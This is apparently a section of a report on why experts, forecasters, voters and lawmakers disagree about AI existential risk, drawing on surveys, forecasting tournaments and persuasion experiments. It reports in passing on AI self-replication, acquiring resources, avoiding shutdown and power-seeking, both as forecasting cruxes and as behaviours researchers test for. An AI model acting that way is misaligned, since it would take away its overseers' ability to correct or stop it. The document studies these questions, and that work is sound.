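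People can encounter an idea without learning the term for it. Half of the respondents thought advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, though most were unfamiliar with the name of the theory that predicts this.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to read one of four short passages and then rated the nine statements again. Random assignment avoids the problem of reverse causation. One passage was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and a third from Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects.

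Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, but the experiment may also have been too small to distinguish anything but a large change from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. The reading also took less than five minutes, and few researchers would revise their view of their own field that quickly. Longer passages of the same kind might also have failed, because at least one participant wanted a different kind of support: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

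### Where opposing arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the steps in the argument at which optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They studied what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently broke each guest's remarks down into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined the results.

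The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For each of these pairs, the models identified the clashing premises and judged which clashes were roots, meaning they would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

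| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual, about the present | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. Speakers cited present facts more than anything else. But given how often they cited each kind of claim, they disagreed about present facts only half as often as expected, and about forecasts more than twice as often.

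LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would leave time for countermeasures, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require flawless software, which nobody has maintained for long, and that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

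One root disagreement that the models classed as factual is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks from which nobody can recover. That is hardly a fact about the present that someone could look up, so the 19% may overstate how much the speakers disagree about such facts.

The low share for values is not simply due to the method missing them. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions and human relationships, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements. That sample was small, but it shows the models can detect a clash of values when speakers express or imply one.

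Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the reasoning that guests expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led the guests to their opinions. Their analysis therefore can't detect a motive that a speaker conceals. A chief executive who fears losing revenue, for example, is unlikely to give that as a premise on a podcast and will probably offer a causal argument instead. The researchers also paired speakers from different years, so some of the disagreements may reflect the date of the interview. Someone who doubted in 2018 that AI would advance quickly might have made a different forecast in 2026.

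Most of these conclusions about existential risk concern how dangerous AI is, but a decision about a safeguard also involves its costs and who bears them. In the researchers' comparison of the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, both men expected AI to eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements were about values. One was whether a change that is beneficial on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms. Two experts who came to agree about existential risk might likewise disagree about what to do.

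### Eight weeks of argument

Podcast guests rarely have to answer their strongest opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has twice funded something closer to a debate. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Hadshar, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

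Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

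The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, debated on an online forum, and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

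| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (forecast at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
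| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The concerned group changed their estimates more than the sceptics did, but largely for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typo.

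Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and its lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarize an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. But the sceptics had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the question, far more than most officials or executives ever will.

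The group was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose its members because they strongly disagreed, so less committed people might have changed their views more. Beliefs also often shift little in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

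#### The search for a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make sceptics worry more, and a no would make the concerned group worry less. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

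Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most useful questions for the concerned group were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. AI's economic effects over the next few years, which feature in many public arguments, mattered little to either group.

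The 5% applies to one question at a time. Several surprising answers together might move participants much further, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about that. Participants may also have missed better questions. Still, they were well informed and spent weeks looking for questions that would settle their dispute, and this was among the best they found.

The table suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly match people at most mental work this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were close. The sceptics expected the danger to be spread over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

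This disagreement reflected different starting points, as one might suspect from Aumann's theorem. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much causes other than evidence, such as motivated reasoning, also contributed.

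#### When the gap does not matter

Many of the sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". These figures were close to the two groups' actual estimates for such an event.

This person's threshold for acting was below 1%. If a safeguard is cheap and effective enough to have a threshold that low, the decision is the same whichever group is right. If a safeguard is costly and has a threshold of 10%, the decision still depends on which group is right. An advocate of inexpensive testing might therefore waste effort trying to move a sceptic from 1% to 25% when they already agree on what to do, though someone arguing for a long pause probably can't avoid the argument about probability.

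Only one participant made the remark, though another sceptic similarly called 1% "a high risk". The remark was also about mass death, but the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, so a 1% threshold would have separated the groups on that question.

### What events have done to the forecasts

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored these shorter-term predictions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening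 by then, and experts 8.6%.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the more worried experts were about as accurate as the other group. Participants who had made better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long term. Progress on such tests had also been a weak crux in the adversarial collaboration, so sceptics could admit they had been wrong about the Olympiad without changing their view of the danger.

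Short-term results are more informative about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Their views about the coming decade were therefore linked to predictions that others could check within a year.

The Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Even if debate brought every expert to the same central forecast, about half of the variation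 would remain.

The panel answers some questions more than once, so its responses can also show whether members change their minds. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, they estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two rounds. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them fell by about half in nine months. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so it fell further behind the experts'.

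On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters' views had seemed fixed in 2022 and 2023, but in this survey they changed more than anyone else's. No debate took place between the two rounds, so the superforecasters most likely changed their views because of what they saw AI do, although the survey can't prove this.

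However, about three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's next survey, which closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%.

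The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first.

These estimates suggest that disagreement about the speed of progress explains only part of the dispute over danger. If two people accepted the median expert's figures, but one was certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, their estimates for 2100 would differ by a factor of five. In the adversarial collaboration, the two medians for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Those medians concerned a different event and came from different people, but the contrast is large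 enough to suggest that most of the gap had other causes.

The panel's experts are also far less worried than some of the people who build AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts the experts' overall estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 with Amodei's, which it gives as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If Amodei has unpublished evidence for so high a figure, publishing it could narrow the gap, but if he has mostly the same evidence as the experts, they are weighing it differently.

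### Which information is missing

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement between their two groups to four questions: how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant way, how often such systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether it would still be hard for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. No expert can look up the answers, because they depend on systems that did not exist at the time of the debate and on what people will do about those systems.

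Existing information might still help some people. Field's survey suggests that many machine-learning researchers have had little contact with the arguments about AI risk, and a short passage is a poor test of what more thorough reading might do. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had done that reading, and it changed their views very little.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask how possible it is, 4/6 is also reasonable.

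Much of the argument about AI risk is about which dangers to count. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a low estimate, and an advocate who also counts dangers that theory makes plausible will give a high one, even if they agree about everything observed so far. New evidence about the undemonstrated dangers would bring their estimates together, but more discussion of the evidence they already share would not.

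Researchers can look at some of those sides early by testing whether today's models seek power or resist being shut down, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics said would change their minds. Evidence about how society responds is also arriving. Two days after the panel's June survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The attack on Hugging Face came later that summer, so the panel's published forecasts don't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

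Other evidence will be harder to get in time. A test on a weaker model can't show for certain how a far more capable one will behave, and a demonstration dramatic enough to convince every sceptic might itself be a disaster. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration won't have answers until 2030. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet by September 2027, governments will have to decide on safeguards before they have those answers.

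## How publics and lawmakers respond to arguments about AI risk

The sceptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks were unusually well informed, and little they heard was new to them. Most voters and lawmakers have spent far less time on the subject, so evidence might change their views more. Most Americans, however, already think there is a problem. In September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A larger share, 86%, would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

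Campaigns to raise awareness of AI risk tend to rely on the deficit model, the assumption that people reject expert advice on risk because they lack facts. With majorities like these, it isn't obvious which facts people still lack.

### What Americans already believe

Americans' opinion of AI has soured over several years. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative than positive views in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Another 37% chose a middle answer. People in other countries are often more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, noted that more adults had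 positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled.

It is easy to read too much into the American figures. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they consider very unlikely, so the 73% do not all expect a catastrophe. The 86% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Quinnipiac's pollsters presented slower development as the drawback of safety standards, and most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. For them slower development is a benefit, so the question did not test whether they would give up something they value for safety.

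Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% preferred the ban. In another pairing, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI and 66% chose the alternative, so advocates and opponents of a ban could each quote a favorable figure from the same survey.

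Many people do not feel that they understand AI. In March 2026, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew just some or hardly anything about it, compared with 51% a year earlier. Over the same year, Americans used AI more and liked it less. They also differ over which dangers worry them most. In September, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Someone in the larger group might support strict controls on who can use a model but see little point in testing whether it obeys its developers.

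Most Americans already seem convinced enough of the risk to support independent standards, so another warning can change few minds about them, though it might change more minds about a halt. When Quinnipiac's pollsters offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. To persuade people who favor a slowdown to support a halt, an advocate would have to show that the danger is greater than they think, or that slowing down would not be enough.

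### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

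In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared audience members' answers to the same question before and after the event. The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to impede the companies building it. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares matched both answers for 89 people, about half of those who attended. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer twice.

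| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, but only two moved down, too few to establish a trend.

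All the groups started with similar estimates, which counts against the simplest explanation for the pattern, that newcomers learned things the others already knew. If that were right, people who had heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps newcomers who choose to attend a lecture about extinction are already unusually worried. Or a first encounter with the argument may raise people's estimates, and time or further reading, some of it critical, may bring them down again. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience only that evening, so they cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

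The study also had no control group, so we don't know how the answers would have changed if the same people had heard a different talk. Some may have felt that a higher number was the expected response, a risk that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares, who co-wrote the study, was the speaker, and Kestin was the moderator. The audience wasn't typical either. Its median estimate before the talk was around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

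The talk changed opinions about priorities even less, because 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

### Which messages work, and for what

Experiments that randomly assign people to messages provide the missing control group, though most test something much shorter than an hour of discussion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

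The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for some critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI already does. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The experiments date from the first half of 2024, and two years of news may have changed how people react to such headlines.

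In politics, arguments usually meet counterarguments. The research group AI Impacts showed arguments for AI risk to about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automatically generated summary, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which suggests that many had no settled probability in mind.

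The message that best convinces people of a danger can differ from the one that best builds support for a safeguard. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, three-quarters of whom read one of three articles about AI risk. The articles gave similar warnings in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised readers' sense of danger the most, while the hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, because it also made readers more confident that regulation would work. People who are already worried probably have more to learn about whether safeguards work than about the danger.

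#### Extinction or electricity bills

Several campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for recruiting the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They think people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential change hard to picture, and see no role for themselves in a story where everyone dies.

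A larger British trial had similar results. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the results as an index on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial measured behavior as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

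People who promote AI have found a similar preference for modest claims. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) tested optimistic messages on 2,004 British adults and found that a promise of shorter waits in the National Health Service did better than dramatic visions of a transformed society. In America, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people did not believe many of the miraculous health claims in a techno-optimist script. People may find dramatic forecasts of any kind hard to believe.

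The forum post compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre. These numbers overstate the petition's relative support, since signing takes much less effort than marching. The town's residents were also asking for something that local officials could grant.

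They were not asking for the safeguards that AI safety researchers care about most, either. Someone who stops a data centre to protect water supplies and electricity bills has not asked for evaluators inside AI companies, and might lose interest once the developer builds elsewhere. The post's author hopes that narrow campaigns will lead to testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, as a campaign about children and social media grew into Britain's broad Online Safety Act. But the author calls this the least proven part of the argument. An advocate who leads with the most popular harm may therefore win support for a different safeguard from the one they want.

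Daily contact with AI does not seem to give people the information they lack. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic one. Weeks later, this experience had made little difference to the workers' views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information changed those views significantly.

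### Whether evidence drives opponents apart

Advocates sometimes fear that more evidence will only harden the other side. The best-known grounds for this fear come from Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about risk. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), which he wrote with colleagues, found that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided about climate change, though no more worried overall. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among people with an egalitarian outlook and less worry among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

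In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 people a table of invented results. When the table described a skin cream, numerate people interpreted it correctly more often than others. When the same numbers described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numeracy helped mostly when the right answer suited the reader's politics, so the most numerate were the most polarized. This looks like motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suits the reasoner. Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2021 and found much weaker evidence that numerate people are especially prone to it.

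A stronger claim is that corrections backfire. *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it. Most attempts to replicate this have failed. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign of it. Nyhan has since written that backfire does not explain why false beliefs last. Corrections usually work a little, but their effect fades or they don't reach the people who need them.

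In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found across many survey experiments on policy that the same information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction, and by similar, usually small amounts.

Kahan and Coppock can both be right. Kahan's climate study compared the opinions of different people at one moment, while Coppock measured how much a message changed opinions. Suppose a message raises support for a safeguard from 20% to 25% in one party and from 60% to 65% in the other. It has persuaded people in both parties, but they are still 40 points apart. The gap comes from other sources, such as values and years of different news. Well-informed people also tend to know best what their own side thinks, which may be why they are further apart. The handgun experiment shows that people can misread a table when they dislike its message,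 but that is different from the evidence moving their opinions in the opposite direction.

Both sides read the same text in Coppock's experiments, but people outside a laboratory often don't. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same AI progress, and Coppock's results suggest that conservatives would also have become more worried if both had taken in the same evidence. The two groups more likely heard different accounts of that evidence from people they trusted, and by then a Republican president was calling the warnings a hoax. Liberals may also have come to distrust an industry whose leaders were courting him. Polls cannot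 distinguish between these explanations.

The partisan divide seems to be fairly new. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. In March 2026, Boffa, Levi and colleagues, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote that AI had still not become a strongly polarizing issue. Majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in Labow's figures. The parties differ more over how serious the danger is. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

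Some of the remaining conservative objections are about what China would do, not about the size of the danger. Engagious found conservative men who worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would meet that objection.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

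In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So the weak effects of headlines do not mean that opinions about policy are fixed, since a few lines of text may just be a poor way to change them.

Part of the change from a single conversation seems to last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In a study of political issues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the initial effect remained after a month.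 An advocate who wants the effect to last until the next election would probably have to repeat the conversation.

Eight weeks of debate hardly changed the sceptical forecasters' views, but they had already considered the main arguments. Most people have never examined their opinion of an economic policy, so a single conversation can change it much more. The self-described experts at Harvard, who also knew the arguments, hardly changed their views either. The 21 points may therefore overstate how much a conversation would sway someone who follows AI policy for a living.

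Persuasion can also change people's minds without informing them. In the 2025 study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Opponents of safeguards can use the same chatbots, and these experiments give no reason to think the side with better evidence would win. A 21-point change therefore does not show that the disagreement came from missing information, because people may have moved towards a conclusion they would drop after hearing the other side's reply.

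Even a lasting change of opinion may not lead to action. In two other preregistered experiments, with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A campaign that judges its messages by what people say they believe could therefore choose the wrong one for getting them to act.

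### What a briefing does to a lawmaker

Officials can change policy when they learn of good evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with mayors and other officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In another, the researchers told randomly selected mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

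That is a large effect for a single meeting, but the conditions were close to ideal. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, a mayor can send them without anyone's permission, and no industry lobbies against them. The research also described a policy that had already worked elsewhere. Almost none of these conditions hold for a law that would let a government stop work on an AI model. Even with the letters, most of the mayors who heard the evidence did not change their policy because of it.

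ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried something similar with British legislators. Leticia García Martínez, who led the meetings, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and May 2025, and that few had found time to keep up with AI. According to the forum post, a team of three eventually persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Extinction was central to the team's case, so the argument that does worst with the public may do better in private meetings with legislators whose job includes national security.

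These figures are the campaign's own counts of its successes, and they lack the comparison that makes the Brazilian result convincing. Legislators who agree to meet ControlAI may already be sympathetic, and some might have signed without a briefing. Still, the meetings probably achieved something, given how little many of the legislators knew beforehand. The campaign's experience does suggest that many legislators lacked information about AI risk.

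#### From a signature to a vote

ControlAI's statement called on Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Legislators risked little by signing it, because it did not specify which models a law would cover, who would enforce it or how it would affect investment, and they could later oppose any particular bill as badly drafted. A vote on a bill settles all of those questions at once, and British party leaders usually expect their members to vote together. The government's AI bill had stalled despite the hundred signatures.

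The threshold for signing is therefore very low. A legislator who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe might sign and then reject a costly law without being inconsistent. The signature shows that the legislator believes there is some risk, but not how much they would give up to reduce it.

Some of what they would give up is political. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a US super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that works against the super PAC. The post also reports 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI in the United States and, in Britain, more than 530 ministerial-level meetings with AI companies and their allies, who outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1.

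Meetings and money do not prove influence, and a minister who wants to understand AI has good reason to talk to the people who build it. Political scientists disagree about how much such access matters in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions. After accounting for the wishes of wealthy people and organized interests, they found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, and that the rich won only slightly more often on the rest.

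Money can affect a legislator's vote without changing anyone's beliefs. A legislator might represent a district with 300,000 voters, 70% of whom want a safeguard. If 1% of those supporters would change their vote over it, opposing the safeguard puts 2,100 votes at risk. If a hostile advertising campaign could turn 1% of all voters against the legislator, supporting the safeguard puts 3,000 at risk, and the advertisements need not mention AI. The legislator might accept everything in a briefing on the risk and still vote no. To change that vote, an advocate would need to increase the share of supporters who would change their vote over the safeguard, since raising support from 70% to 80% would put only 300 more votes at risk.

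### Why concern rarely decides votes

AI ranked only 22nd among voters' priorities in the poll that Hashim and colleagues cited, which is compatible with everything above. In an election, voters must weigh one concern against another because each candidate comes with a position on every issue, and someone who wants AI slowed may care more about rent.

Voters also have no obvious way to express their concern. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to choose between them on that issue, however frightened they are. This is an unusual information problem, because these voters could learn a great deal about AI risk and still vote as before, whereas a list of how their representatives had voted on AI bills might change their choice.

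People also want different things done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many feel that way about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the article, put job losses first and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near him. Testing models for dangerous behaviour would do nothing about job losses. He and someone who fears extinction both count as concerned about AI, but a candidate could satisfy either of them and disappoint the other.

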